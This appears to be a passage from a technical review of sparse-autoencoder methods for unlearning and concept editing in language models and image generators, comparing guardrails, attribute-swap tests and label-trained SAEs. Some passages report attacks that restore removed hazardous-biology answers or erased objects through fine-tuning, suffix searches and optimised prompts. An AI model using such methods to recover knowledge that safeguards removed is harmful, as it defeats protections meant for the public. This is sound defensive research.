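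Neither method repairs the latents. A higher threshold makes a latent miss more cases, and Refusal Clamp doesn't try to remove the biology direction. Refusal Clamp also doesn't seem to make the model refuse, since setting the refusal latent to −500 reverses its normal effect. When the researchers searched for a text suffix that would recover an answer, the model produced gibberish, as the RMU model did. This suggests that the clamp disrupts the model's output once the detector flags the subject.

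Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, base the decision on the whole prompt. Their method, Dynamic SAE Guardrails, works in three steps:

1. Select latents whose average squared activation is much higher on hazardous text than on ordinary text.
2. For each prompt, calculate the share of tokens on which at least one selected latent fires.
3. If this share is higher than on, say, 95% of ordinary passages, set every selected latent to a large negative value on every token. Otherwise, change nothing.

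The third step matters for absorption because ordinary clamping does nothing on tokens where the latent is inactive. The guardrail also acts on those tokens if enough other tokens have triggered it, so it can work even when a latent misses part of its concept. It is still a workaround, because it overwrites the missed part instead of finding the latents that represent it.

On the questions that gemma-2-2b-it always answered correctly, the guardrail reduced accuracy to 29.6%, close to guessing, compared with 50.0% for RMU and 59.2% for the method of Farrell and colleagues. Every method was limited to settings that kept at least 99% of the model's MMLU accuracy. When Muhamed and colleagues clamped their selected latents without the prompt-level decision, strong clamps still removed the answers but lowered MMLU accuracy. Much of the side effect in the earlier work therefore probably came from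 acting on harmless text.

Even latents chosen only because their labels matched "Biology" beat RMU when combined with a suitable threshold. This is good evidence that the method needs only a reliable sign of the subject, not a latent for the hazardous knowledge itself.

The guardrail left other traces of what it was meant to remove. In one test, it reduced the model's ability to answer questions about news articles by 98.5%, but its ability to reproduce their text by only 44.2%. Fine-tuning on the WMDP-Bio questions also gradually restored correct answers, even with the guardrail active during testing.

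Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder*, use the SAE purely for detection. Their method, ARIA, trains a linear classifier on how often and how strongly latents fire as the model writes. When the classifier recognises the unwanted subject, the model answers "I don't know", and otherwise it runs unchanged. If that reply never reveals anything, then

$$\text{average leakage} \le (\text{share of cases missed}) \times (\text{maximum leakage})$$

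The false alarm rate limits the damage to other subjects. ARIA reduced accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions well below that of competing methods that change the model's weights, while MMLU accuracy stayed within 1% of the original.

Absorption should matter less to a classifier like this than to an ablation. If the latent for a general subject doesn't fire on one of its cases, the classifier can use the more specific latent that does. However, ARIA's success is little evidence of whether SAEs isolate knowledge, because the method doesn't require them to.

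### Training latents for the target

The contrastive SAE of Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026), in *Neuralyzing the Trace*, changes the latents themselves. The task was to make models forget particular authors in TOFU, a dataset of questions about invented writers. A narrow target like this raises a problem that differs from absorption. If the concepts in an activation vary independently, the reconstruction loss is approximately

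$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = \sum_j E_j\,(1 - C_j)$$

where $E_j$ is the energy of concept $j$, meaning its average squared size, and $C_j$ is the share of that energy that the SAE captures. An SAE gains more by improving its reconstruction of high-energy concepts. In one small model, the three strongest directions of the background had 329 times as much energy as the three strongest that remained in the text about the authors. At that ratio, capturing 1% more of the background reduces the loss about three times as much as capturing the whole target. The SAE therefore has little reason to give the target its own latent, and may blend it into broader ones.

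The new SAE, called SCALPEL, has two blocks of latents, one for structure that all the text shares and one for the targets. The researchers rewrote the facts about each author in many ways, including paraphrases, short biographies and translations into another language and back. An extra loss term trains the target block to represent different versions of the same author's facts similarly and ordinary text differently. The edit then subtracts only the target block's latents.

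Zehavi and colleagues measured a latent's selectivity by dividing its average activation on one author by its average on the background. For the five best latents per author, the ratio was about 1.9 in a standard SAE, 4.0 in a contrastive SAE without separate blocks, and 24.5 in SCALPEL. More selective latents generally allowed more forgetting for the same damage. In three models of 1 to 2 billion parameters, SCALPEL clearly beat the standard SAE and was competitive with RMU.

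This fixes isolation, at least for a target known in advance. It is unclear whether it also fixes completeness, because latents can be highly selective for an author and still miss some of the facts. Zehavi and colleagues didn't measure absorption or splitting. They also adjusted the strength of the subtraction, so the main comparison doesn't show how well plain zeroing would work.

### The effect of the layer

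The unlearning test in SAEBench evaluates latents as they are, without repairing them or working around their faults. Karvonen and colleagues apply the method of Farrell and colleagues with 16 settings per SAE, varying the selection threshold, the number of latents and the strength of the clamp. They keep the settings that preserve more than 99% accuracy on the MMLU questions, and base the score on the lowest WMDP-Bio accuracy among them.

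SAEs from layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B scored near zero on unlearning at every width, from 16,000 latents to a million. Earlier layers gave better results. Absorption gets worse with width, so if it were the main obstacle at the late layers, the narrower SAEs should have done better. More likely, the model has already used the knowledge by then, or moved it to tokens where the selected latents don't fire. It is also possible that some settings removed the answers but failed the MMLU requirement, which the score would not show.

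Differences in unlearning between types of SAE also don't match their differences in absorption. ReLU SAEs did worse than every other type on absorption, but about as well on unlearning. Negative clamping could hide the difference, since it tests completeness less strictly than zeroing does.

### Knowledge that remains after the answers stop

*Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow*, a 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning paper, suggests that even if an SAE had a perfectly clean latent for French, suppressing it might not remove French from the model. Ablating one French-specific latent in Google's Gemma 3 suppressed the model's French output, but the model could still understand French, and its MMLU performance was intact. Testing only whether the model could write French would have made the removal look successful.

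The split between writing and understanding fits a broader account of multilingual models. According to *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026), early layers process language-specific features, middle layers represent meaning in a form shared across languages, and late layers prepare output in a particular language. A latent could therefore be a complete and well-isolated control for the output language without containing the ability to understand French. But this result comes from a language, and knowledge of a subject like virology may not divide the same way.

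Weight-changing methods may also suppress knowledge without deleting it. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined 12 unlearning methods meant to make image classifiers forget one class, such as birds. They used an SAE to find latents specific to the class, then steered the unlearned classifier with those latents' values from the original classifier. If the unlearned classifier recognised birds again, they concluded that unlearning had only suppressed the class.

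By this test, most methods only suppressed the concept. Training on random labels had reduced accuracy on birds to 0%, and steering restored it to 100%. Steering even raised accuracy from 0% to more than 95% in a pretrained model that had been fine-tuned again without bird pictures, which the researchers attribute to the model's earlier training on a much larger set of images. Accuracy stayed at 0% with a method that resets some of the network's layers. In the original classifiers, zeroing 20 latents for birds lowered accuracy on that class by 95 to 99 percentage points and hardly affected the others. Zeroing therefore does not fail for SAEs in general, although it fails in language models.

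However, the restoration test adds information about the class as well as measuring what remains, because it changes each chosen latent by ten times the difference between its original and unlearned values. A high score shows that the later layers can still detect the class from its usual direction, but not necessarily that the unlearned activation still contained that information. Likewise, resetting layers could produce a score of 0% by destroying their ability to detect the class.

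Samanta and colleagues avoid this problem by using a toy network whose features they know. They trained it to stop reporting one feature while keeping the part that encodes the input fixed. The network's output for that feature then scored 0.505 at distinguishing inputs with the feature from those without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Restoring a single bias, a constant that doesn't depend on the input, raised the score to 0.815. The network still encoded the feature, but its signal had been below the threshold for output. When they trained the encoder too, the feature's contribution almost disappeared and restoring the bias no longer helped, although more flexible classifiers could still detect some of it.

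Editing latents while a language model runs is closer to the case with the fixed encoder, because the weights that produce the knowledge don't change. Better latents would make such an edit more precise, but deleting the knowledge would require changing the weights. *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025) uses SAE directions to guide weight updates. Zehavi and colleagues expect this to work for broad subjects that are easy to separate from the rest, but not for narrow ones that overlap heavily with what the model should keep.

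## Attribute-swapping tests: changing a city's country but not its continent

Unlearning scores for a subject as broad as virology don't show which facts an edit disturbed. Cities are easier to study because each has one country and one continent, and a researcher can ask a model about either. RAVEL, a dataset from Huang and colleagues, uses such facts to test whether a group of latents carries one attribute of a city without the others.

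### Copying latents from Tokyo to Paris

Suppose a researcher has chosen a set $S$ of latents that should carry a city's country. The test has three steps:

1. Run the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and record the latents on "Tokyo".
2. Run it on "Paris is in the country of", but replace the values of the latents in $S$ on "Paris" with the recorded ones. The model should answer "Japan".
3. Make the same replacement in "Paris is in the continent of". The model should still answer "Europe".

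This edit is called an interchange intervention. It changes the SAE's reconstruction of "Paris" to

$$x' = \hat{x}^{\text{Paris}} + \sum_{i \in S} \left(f_i^{\text{Tokyo}} - f_i^{\text{Paris}}\right) d_i$$

Unlike negative clamping, the swap sets each latent to a value it has on a real input. It can also activate a latent that was inactive on "Paris", which neither zeroing nor clamping can do.

The cause score is the share of swaps that change the target attribute to the second city's value. The isolation score is the share that leave the other attributes unchanged, and the overall score is the average of the two. An edit that changes nothing scores about 50% overall because its isolation score is almost perfect and its cause score is near zero. Copying the whole activation also scores about 50%, with an almost perfect cause score and an isolation score near zero.

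For deletion, the isolation score is more informative than the cause score. If the latents for "France" also encode "Europe", zeroing them will damage both. A high cause score is weaker evidence of completeness, for the same reason that a successful clamp is.

Researchers often choose the set $S$ by training a binary mask. Each latent gets an adjustable number $m_i$, which sets how much of its value comes from each city:

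$$f_i = \left(1 - \sigma(m_i/T)\right) f_i^{\text{Paris}} + \sigma(m_i/T)\, f_i^{\text{Tokyo}}$$

Training adjusts these numbers to make the model give the desired answers as often as possible. Meanwhile the temperature $T$ falls, which pushes each $\sigma(m_i/T)$ towards 0 (keep) or 1 (swap). The mask can pick any combination of latents but can't change what each latent represents.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the directions themselves. In one common form, it finds $k$ directions at right angles to each other, stacks them as the rows of a matrix $W$, and swaps only the part of the activation that lies along them:

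$$x' = x^{\text{Paris}} + W^{\top}W\left(x^{\text{Tokyo}} - x^{\text{Paris}}\right)$$

DAS requires the correct answer for every training swap, so it can't discover unknown concepts as an SAE might. Researchers use it to estimate how well any set of directions could separate two attributes. It also edits the activation directly, so it introduces no reconstruction error.

### The first results, on Llama 2

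Huang and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on Llama 2 7B, using Wikipedia sentences that mentioned the entities in the test. They chose latents with a sparse linear classifier instead of a mask. Across cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, the SAEs scored 48.6% on held-out entities. A version of DAS trained for both cause and isolation scored 60.1%. The model answered about 95% of the questions correctly before any edit, so leaving it unedited would have scored about 48%.

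For cities, the average combines two opposite failures. Swapping the country latents changed the country 70.0% of the time but left the other attributes unchanged only 40.4% of the time. Swapping the continent latents left the other attributes unchanged 82.5% of the time but changed the continent only 15.2% of the time. The version of DAS trained both to change the target attribute and to preserve the others did much better on these weak points, leaving the other attributes unchanged in 82.7% of country swaps and changing the continent in 69.2% of continent swaps.

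The isolation score for country is an average over continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone, so it doesn't show how often the continent changed.

### Forty cities in GPT-2 small

Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) tested only country and continent in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*. GPT-2 small is a weak model, so they put five worked examples before each question. They kept only the 40 cities that are a single token and whose country and continent the model got right.

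The tests covered four published SAEs. OpenAI's was a TopK SAE, and Joseph Bloom's had the standard design with an L1 penalty. The other two came from Apollo Research, which trained them "end-to-end", meaning the loss also rewarded them for preserving the model's output. One of these two also had a loss term for preserving the activations in later layers.

For each SAE, Chaudhary and Geiger trained one mask to change the country while keeping the continent, and another to do the reverse. They did the same with the model's neurons as a baseline. The table shows results for the country swaps at layer 1, in percent. The last column shows how often the model still answered correctly when given the SAE's reconstruction with no swap.

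| What the swap used | Country changed | Continent kept | Score | Correct after reconstruction alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 96 | 46 | 71 | 100 |
| DAS | 94 | 93 | 94 | 100 |
| OpenAI SAE | 95 | 51 | 73 | 95 |
| Bloom SAE | 49 | 36 | 43 | 56 |
| Apollo SAE, end-to-end | 84 | 24 | 54 | 67 |
| Apollo SAE, with later layers | 86 | 33 | 59 | 1 |

With OpenAI's SAE, the model named the new country after 95% of swaps but kept the right continent after only 51%. The overall score of 73 is the average of these two results, so the gap between them isn't visible in it.

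Continent swaps failed in the opposite direction. The same SAE kept the country 97% of the time but produced the new continent only 49% of the time. Results for neurons were almost identical, at 97% and 48%, while DAS reached 99% and 94%. At layer 5, OpenAI's SAE scored 70 on country swaps, compared with 73 for neurons and 94 for DAS. Across all layers tested, no SAE clearly outperformed neurons, and only OpenAI's matched them.

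Even 51% may overstate how often the SAE separated the two attributes. When both cities are in Europe, "Europe" is the right answer whether or not the continent information was copied. If 24 of the 40 cities were in Europe, 8 in North America and 8 in Asia, 44% of randomly chosen pairs would share a continent. Copying the whole activation would then change almost every country but still appear to keep the continent 44% of the time. If nothing were copied, every country would stay the same, yet the new continent would appear correct 44% of the time.

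The masks mostly seem to have swapped a great deal or very little, instead of isolating either attribute. For neurons, the country mask swapped 89% of the units and the continent mask only 12%. For OpenAI's SAE, the country mask swapped about 70% of the active latents and the continent mask about 30%. The mask's loss didn't penalize selecting too many latents, so these shares don't show how many are needed to change the country.

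### Larger models

SAEBench's version of RAVEL uses Gemma-2-2B and covers the country, continent and language of cities, as well as three attributes of Nobel laureates. Karvonen and colleagues trained each mask on 7,000 examples, half testing cause and half testing isolation, and evaluated it on 3,000 others. As a supervised comparison, they trained DAS together with a mask, which scored 0.87. They trained this combination for ten passes through the data instead of two because DAS has more parameters.

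SAEs with a higher L0 scored better, even above an L0 of 400, as they did on TPP. Karvonen and colleagues again suggest composition as the cause, but absorption or reconstruction error would produce the same trend, since SAEs with more active latents usually have less of both.

*MIB* (Mueller et al., 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, repeated the city test with published SAEs for Gemma-2 and Llama 3.1. Its scores again give equal weight to swaps that should change the answer and swaps that shouldn't. The table shows the scores for Gemma-2 at the best layer, in percent.

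| What the swap used | Continent | Country |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 85 | 67 |
| Neurons, chosen by a mask | 71 | 65 |
| SAE latents, chosen by a mask | 72 | 56 |
| Whole activation | 62 | 57 |

Choosing latents with a mask worked no better for country than copying everything. It helped for continent, but no more than choosing neurons did. The poor results in GPT-2 small therefore don't come only from that model's weakness or its older SAEs. Even DAS only partly separated the country in Gemma-2, so some of the difficulty may come from the model itself.

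### What absorption predicts

A city in France is always in Europe, so country and continent form the kind of hierarchy that leads to absorption. Karvonen and colleagues use India and Asia as an example. To see the effect on a swap in the toy model, suppose that the activation for "Paris" is the sum of a France direction and a Europe direction, and that the activation for "Tokyo" is the sum of a Japan direction and an Asia direction.

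A clean SAE has separate latents for France, Japan, Europe and Asia. In an absorbing SAE, the France latent also encodes Europe, the Japan latent also encodes Asia, and the continent latents don't fire on either city. The table shows which of these attributes the representation of "Paris" contains after each swap.

| Edit to "Paris" | Clean SAE | Absorbing SAE |
|---|---|---|
| None | France + Europe | France + Europe |
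| Swap the country latents | Japan + Europe | Japan + Asia |
| Swap the continent latents | France + Asia | France + Europe |

If absorption occurs, swapping a city's country should therefore also change its continent, and swapping its continent should have no effect. Both failures appear in the results from OpenAI's SAE, and the results on Llama 2 look similar. Partial absorption would make both failures less consistent.

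The hierarchy also extends down to cities, since "Paris" implies France. An SAE may have a latent for Paris that carries both its country and its continent, and then no choice of latents could separate the two. City-specific latents would be a particular problem for a mask or classifier tested on unseen cities. If Lyon isn't among the training cities, training gives no evidence about whether to include a latent that fires only on "Lyon".

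Neither Chaudhary and Geiger nor Karvonen and colleagues measured whether country or city latents had absorbed the continent. The link to absorption rests on theory and on a pattern of errors that other causes can also produce.

### Other explanations

The neuron baseline gives the strongest reason to doubt that absorption explains the SAE's errors. Its errors were almost the same as those of OpenAI's SAE, but absorption by an SAE can't explain them because no sparsity penalty shaped the neurons. Huang and colleagues found something similar in Llama 2. With four supervised methods that don't use a sparse dictionary, including ordinary DAS, changing most city attributes tended to change the continent too. Adding isolation to the training goal of DAS greatly reduced this. The continent seems easy to disturb whatever units the edit uses.

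Reconstruction damage explains some of the low scores, but not the errors of the best SAE, OpenAI's. With Bloom's SAE, reconstruction alone reduced correct answers to 56%, so 49% country accuracy after swapping is close to the most one could expect. OpenAI's SAE preserved 95% of the answers, but the continent was still wrong after 49% of country swaps.

The results for the Apollo SAE with the extra loss term are harder to explain. With its reconstruction, the model kept only 1% of its answers, but swaps through the same SAE gave the right country 86% of the time. Perhaps the trained mask found a combination of latents that worked when the plain reconstruction didn't, or the two measurements handled the activation differently. Either way, its score is poor evidence about absorption.

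The problem may also lie in the mask's training, which uses gradual adjustment to make thousands of yes-or-no choices and can settle on a poor set of features even when a better one exists. A failed mask therefore doesn't show that the SAE lacks a clean set. Chaudhary and Geiger made the search easier by training and testing on the same 40 cities, so this explanation is less likely for their results, but still possible.

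Training methods that reduce first-letter absorption have had mixed results on RAVEL. Matryoshka SAEs had the best RAVEL scores in SAEBench, but the penalty in *C²R* reduced absorption and left the RAVEL score about the same.

### Whether the test asks for something impossible

No real city is in both Japan and Europe. A model might store only the country and compute the continent from it in a later layer. Any edit that changed the country would then also change the continent, no matter how good the SAE is.

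The DAS results address part of this objection. In GPT-2 small, DAS changed the country 94% of the time and kept the continent 93% of the time, so the model can give the new country and the original continent for the same edited city. Chaudhary and Geiger conclude that separate subspaces carry the two attributes, and that an SAE whose latents spanned those subspaces could do as well as DAS. But an SAE's loss doesn't reward finding these subspaces, and if absorption lets the SAE use one fewer active latent, the loss favours mixing them.

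The 94 may overstate how well DAS works. DAS was trained and tested on the same 40 cities, and with 768 numbers in each activation, it could easily find directions that work for those cities and few others. On held-out cities in Llama 2, the version trained for both goals changed the country only 65.6% of the time.

DAS might also steer the model instead of finding a distinction that the model normally uses. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) discuss this risk in *HyperDAS* for a more powerful method, in which a second network chooses where and how to edit. On cities in Llama 3 8B, one version changed the target attribute 76.9% of the time and kept the others 90.9% of the time, compared with 55.8% and 77.9% for the earlier method. But such a network could keep the other attributes intact without separating them from the target, by detecting which attribute the question asks about and leaving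 the activation alone whenever that isn't the target. To prevent this, Sun and colleagues hid that information from the network.

More flexible methods may raise the estimate of what is possible, but they also make that estimate harder to interpret. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that later entries to the part of *MIB* that tests how well methods locate concepts improved substantially by using non-linear methods. If the model stores some attributes in a non-linear form, an SAE that adds up fixed directions may be unable to separate them, even without absorption.

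### A test that would decide

Researchers could find out whether absorption causes the continent errors by measuring both in the same cities:

1. Train a linear probe for each continent. Huang and colleagues' probes identified the continent of 96% of unseen cities from an early layer of Llama 2, so a good direction should be available.
2. Find the SAE's main latents for each continent. For every city, calculate how much of the continent direction comes from other latents, using the fractional absorption score from SAEBench.
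3. Swap countries between cities on different continents, and record when the continent changes. Leave out cities for which reconstruction alone already gives a wrong answer.
4. Compare the absorption scores with the continent errors, city by city.

If absorption causes the errors, they should be concentrated in cities whose continent comes mainly from country or city latents. If they are just as common where the main continent latents work properly, something else is the cause. Forty cities would be too few for this test, but RAVEL contains 3,552. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* measures absorption from labels and activations alone, so a simpler version could skip the probe and count how often the continent latent is inactive while a narrower one fires. That count wouldn't show whether the narrower latent supplies the continent.

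A correlation might still have another cause. For example, the model may have learned less about some cities, which could make both their latents and its answers less reliable. Researchers could check this with the method that Chanin and colleagues used on "short", by removing the part of each swapped country latent's decoder direction that lies along the continent probe. If the model then places Paris in Japan and in Europe, the continent information in the country latents caused the error. If it still answers "Asia", the model probably derives the continent from the country, and even an SAE without absorption would fail the test.

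## Unlearning experiments in image generators

Researchers working on image generators have retrained SAEs to give each concept its own latents, then measured whether deletion improved. Most of the experiments on language models used SAEs trained without regard to the concept to be deleted, with exceptions such as the contrastive SAE for invented authors. Retraining comes closer to a test of cause and effect than comparing existing SAEs does, because the researchers change how the latents represent a concept.

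### Removing an object or a style

A text-to-image diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion turns random noise into a picture over a series of steps. At each step, parts of the network called cross-attention blocks use the prompt to shape the picture. Each block outputs a grid of activations, one for each patch of the picture, and an SAE can rewrite these just as it rewrites a token's activation.

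Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, trained two such SAEs without labels, one at the block that mattered most for objects and one at the block that mattered most for styles. Each has 20,480 latents, about 32 of which fire on a patch. To find the latents for a concept, they compared pictures with and without it and gave latent $i$ the score

$$s_i = \frac{\bar f_i^{\text{ with}}}{\sum_j \bar f_j^{\text{ with}}} - \frac{\bar f_i^{\text{ without}}}{\sum_j \bar f_j^{\text{ without}}}$$

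where $\bar f_i$ is the latent's average activation on each set. The score is the latent's share of all activation on pictures with the concept, minus its share on the others.

During image generation, the method replaces a chosen latent's activation $f_i$ with $\gamma \bar f_i^{\text{ with}} f_i$, where $\gamma$ is negative, on every patch where $f_i$ is above its usual average. This resembles negative clamping and also misses patches where the latent doesn't fire, but the push grows with the latent's activation.

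One latent and $\gamma = -1$ were enough for each style. For objects, Cywiński and Deja tuned both settings, using values of $\gamma$ from −1 to −30 and an average of 1.9 latents. Their reported thresholds work out to one latent for eight objects, two for six, and three for the other six, including flowers.

### Scores for forgetting and retention

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *UnlearnCanvas*, built the benchmark that these studies share. It has pictures of 20 kinds of object in 60 artistic styles, of which the SAE studies use 50. After an edit, the model generates pictures from prompts such as "An image of dogs in Cartoon style", and trained classifiers label the results. If the edit is meant to remove dogs, the main scores are:

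- unlearning accuracy, the share of requested dog pictures that the classifier doesn't recognise as dogs
- in-domain retention, the share of pictures of other objects that it still recognises
- cross-domain retention, the share of pictures whose style it still recognises

Papers usually average three scores: unlearning accuracy, which is how often the target is no longer recognised, and how often other objects and styles still are. This average can mislead. An unedited model would score about 0, 100 and 100, an average of 67. ESD, a fine-tuning method, averaged only 64, because it made 92% of target objects unrecognisable but preserved only 56% of other objects and 44% of styles. Unlearning accuracy also counts a ruined picture as a success. After ESD removed an object, the classifier mostly labelled the pictures "sea" or "trees" because they no longer showed anything clear.

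In its first version, SAeUron averaged 97.9 for styles but only 83.7 for objects.

### Tying each concept to one latent

Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *SAEmnesia*, attribute the weaker results on objects to feature splitting. They therefore took an unsupervised SAE, assigned each object and style to the latent with the highest score for it, and continued training with labels taken from the prompts. The new loss is

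$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} + \beta\,(\mathcal{L}_{\text{CA}} + \eta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DC}}) + \lambda \lVert v \rVert_1$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}}$ is the usual reconstruction loss and $v$ is the list of activations before the TopK step. The concept assignment loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CA}}$ averages $-\log \sigma(v_c)$ over the concepts in the picture, where $v_c$ is the activation of the latent assigned to concept $c$. This loss falls as those latents fire more strongly. The decorrelation loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{DC}}$ is the average correlation between object latents and style latents, so it penalizes a dog latent that rises and falls with the latent for a particular style.

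This loss rewards the assigned latent for firing but doesn't directly stop other latents from encoding part of the same concept, as happens in absorption.

The main evidence of splitting is the scores. For "Flowers", the highest score in the unsupervised SAE was 0.0166, and many latents had similarly low scores. After training with labels, latent 11979 stood out at 0.0404. But a low top score can occur without splitting. With 32 latents active on each patch, a latent of average strength that fired on every patch of every flower picture, and nowhere else, would score only 1/32, or about 0.031. If flowers filled half of each picture, a latent of average strength that fired on exactly the flower patches would score about 0.016. The higher score after training may also mean only that the latent fires more strongly, which $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CA}}$ rewards.

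Maps of where the latents fire are better evidence. The unsupervised SAE's top latents for buildings and rabbits covered only parts of them, and less than the labelled latents did. Similarly, when Cywiński and Deja had GPT-4o describe their rabbit latents, it mentioned faces, eyes and ears. Suppressing a latent for rabbit faces would not change the patches that show the body.

Cassano and colleagues also found that a simple classifier could identify objects from the top latent alone almost as well as from all latents together. This shows that the assigned latent is enough to detect the concept, but other latents may also encode it. Zeroing the assigned latent and training a new classifier on the rest would test this directly.

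### The size of the gain

Using one latent per object, SAEmnesia averaged 91.51 on objects, 9.22 points above SAeUron's 82.29. However, the SAeUron figure comes from a new run by Cassano and colleagues. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) lists much better published figures for SAeUron, and reports a separate run of it that averaged 89.4. The paper also proposes another method, SAEParate. The table shows the results for objects, in percent.

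| Method | Target removed | Other objects kept | Styles kept | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron, first version | 84.2 | 90.1 | 76.8 | 83.7 |
| SAeUron, run for the SAEmnesia paper | 87.2 | 85.6 | 74.1 | 82.3 |
| SAeUron, figures in the SAEParate paper | 78.8 | 95.5 | 95.6 | 90.0 |
| SAEmnesia | 94.7 | 91.4 | 88.5 | 91.5 |
| SAEParate | 95.2 | 95.9 | 94.3 | 95.1 |

SAEmnesia's gain shrinks to 1.6 points when measured against the best figures for SAeUron. SAEmnesia removes more target objects but preserves fewer other objects and styles, a trade-off that a stronger intervention might also produce.

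SAEmnesia's multipliers average −6.6, compared with −21.3 for SAeUron, but its edit isn't necessarily weaker. The edit multiplies a latent's activation by both the multiplier and the latent's average activation, so its size grows roughly with the square of how strongly the latent fires. If SAEmnesia's labelled latents fire 1.8 times as strongly as SAeUron's, the two edits are about equal.

SAeUron already used one latent per style, and labels raised the average for styles only from 98.10 to 98.19. This fits the idea that splitting caused the weaker results on objects, although style scores had little room to improve. A better test would compare the gain for flowers, which had three latents in SAeUron, with the gain for objects that had one. Cassano and colleagues don't report that comparison.

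### Concepts that still interfere

Giving each concept its own latent doesn't always keep similar concepts apart. In SAeUron, a latent shared by cats and dogs was the most active one at 10 of the generation steps, and the main SAEmnesia model did not reduce that number. The decorrelation loss compares objects with styles but not with other objects. Cassano and colleagues list interference between similar concepts as a limitation.

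Less overlap didn't guarantee better deletion either. One labelled variant, trained from scratch with a different loss, had no overlap between cats and dogs but averaged only 69.2, partly because its edits preserved only 42.5% of styles. Three of the ten labelled variants scored below the researchers' SAeUron baseline.

Interference also builds up when unlearning several concepts. After removing nine objects in turn, SAEmnesia had an unlearning accuracy of 92.4%, but its retention had fallen to 60.9%. SAeUron had an unlearning accuracy of 64% and retention of 48.4%.

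SAEmnesia required two latents to remove nudity. On a set of risky prompts, an automatic detector counted 743 exposed body parts in the original model's images. Suppressing one SAEmnesia latent reduced the count to 47 and suppressing two reduced it to 9, while SAeUron reduced it to 18 by suppressing 205 latents. The researchers had trained the SAEmnesia SAE on two separate prompts, "naked man" and "naked woman", so the number of latents a concept needs depends partly on how researchers divide the labels.

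### Separating concepts that share latents

Kim and colleagues instead argue that sparse training lets related concepts share latents, so suppressing one concept harms others. For example, when SAeUron removes "dogs in Cartoon style", it also damages "flowers in Cartoon style".

SAEParate adds a contrastive loss, which pulls together the latent patterns of pictures with the same label and pushes apart those with different labels. For each training sample $i$, the method averages the latents' activations over the patches, giving more weight to patches that the diffusion model links to the concept's words. It then scales the result to length 1, which gives $u_i$. If $P(i)$ is the set of other samples with the same label and $N$ is the number of samples in the batch, the loss is

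$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{j \in P(i)} \log \frac{\exp(u_i \cdot u_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i}\exp(u_i \cdot u_k/\tau)}$$

The total loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}$, with $\tau = 0.07$. Suppose a dog picture has a similarity of 0.9 with another dog picture and 0.8 with a cat picture, and the batch contains nothing else. Its $\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}$ is about 0.21. If the similarity with the cat picture falls to 0.1, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}$ is almost zero.

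To remove a combination such as "dogs in Cartoon style", SAEParate counts two samples as matching only if they share both object and style. It gives four times the usual weight to pairs that share just one. It also adds a layer to the encoder to separate concepts that a single layer can't.

UnlearnCanvas includes a test for combinations. The table shows the results, in percent, from a version of SAEmnesia in which Kim and colleagues gave each combination its own latent.

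| Method | Target removed | Other objects, same style | Same object, other styles | Unrelated pictures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 63.0 | 17.0 | 75.8 | 71.9 | 56.9 |
| SAEmnesia, adapted | 81.0 | 59.6 | 11.2 | 54.6 | 51.6 |
| SAEParate | 94.1 | 93.5 | 91.7 | 98.8 | 94.5 |

An unedited model would average about 75, so only SAEParate does better than leaving the model alone.

To remove a single object, SAEParate suppresses 2.4 latents on average, more than SAeUron or SAEmnesia. The latents it selects for different objects don't overlap. A concept split among several latents can therefore still be deleted cleanly if researchers can find those latents and no other concept depends on them.

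An experiment with dog breeds comes closest to the parent and child concepts of the toy models. After SAeUron removed golden retrievers, the model retained 33% accuracy on 13 other breeds, compared with 77% for SAEParate. SAeUron probably suppressed latents that respond to dogs in general. Absorption alone wouldn't explain the damage, because a golden retriever latent that had absorbed "dog" would still fire only on golden retrievers.

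### Damage from the edit

Some of the errors may come from the edit rather than the latents. In *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) found that strong suppression pushes activations outside the range the diffusion model normally produces, which distorts the picture. They used existing SAEs only to detect patches that contained the unwanted object, then replaced the activations there with activations from elsewhere in the same picture. The average score for objects rose to as much as 95.3, which is 3.8 points above SAEmnesia's. A different edit can therefore improve deletion without changing how the latents represent concepts. The replacement can also extend to neighbouring patches, which would cover some that the latents miss.

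Attacks on the edited models don't conclusively show whether an object has been removed. When researchers added optimised text to the prompts, SAEmnesia's unlearning accuracy fell from 97.6% to 57.5%, and SAeUron's from 83.7% to 34.2%. But Cywiński and Deja, who also saw a large drop, point out that the classifier has to name an object even when the picture shows none, so an attack can succeed because the classifier names the removed object by chance. In their tests, the attack hardly changed the pictures' measured similarity to the removed object's name, which went from 0.233 to 0.240.

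### Separating the effect of labels

Training an SAE with labels can reduce splitting and sharing, but it also adds information about the concepts that the benchmark tests for removal. An SAE trained with labels might remove flowers better simply because it has learned a more accurate flower direction, as a linear probe would. SAeUron also uses labels, but only to choose latents after training.

Kim and colleagues ruled out some other explanations for SAEParate's results. Training SAeUron for as long as SAEParate lowered its average for objects from 89.4 to 88.6. In a smaller experiment with an eighth of the training prompts, an ordinary SAE averaged 84.1. Adding only the extra encoder layer lowered this to 80.6, adding only the contrastive loss raised it to 90.2, and adding both raised it to 95.2. The improvement therefore depended on the contrastive loss, which requires labels.

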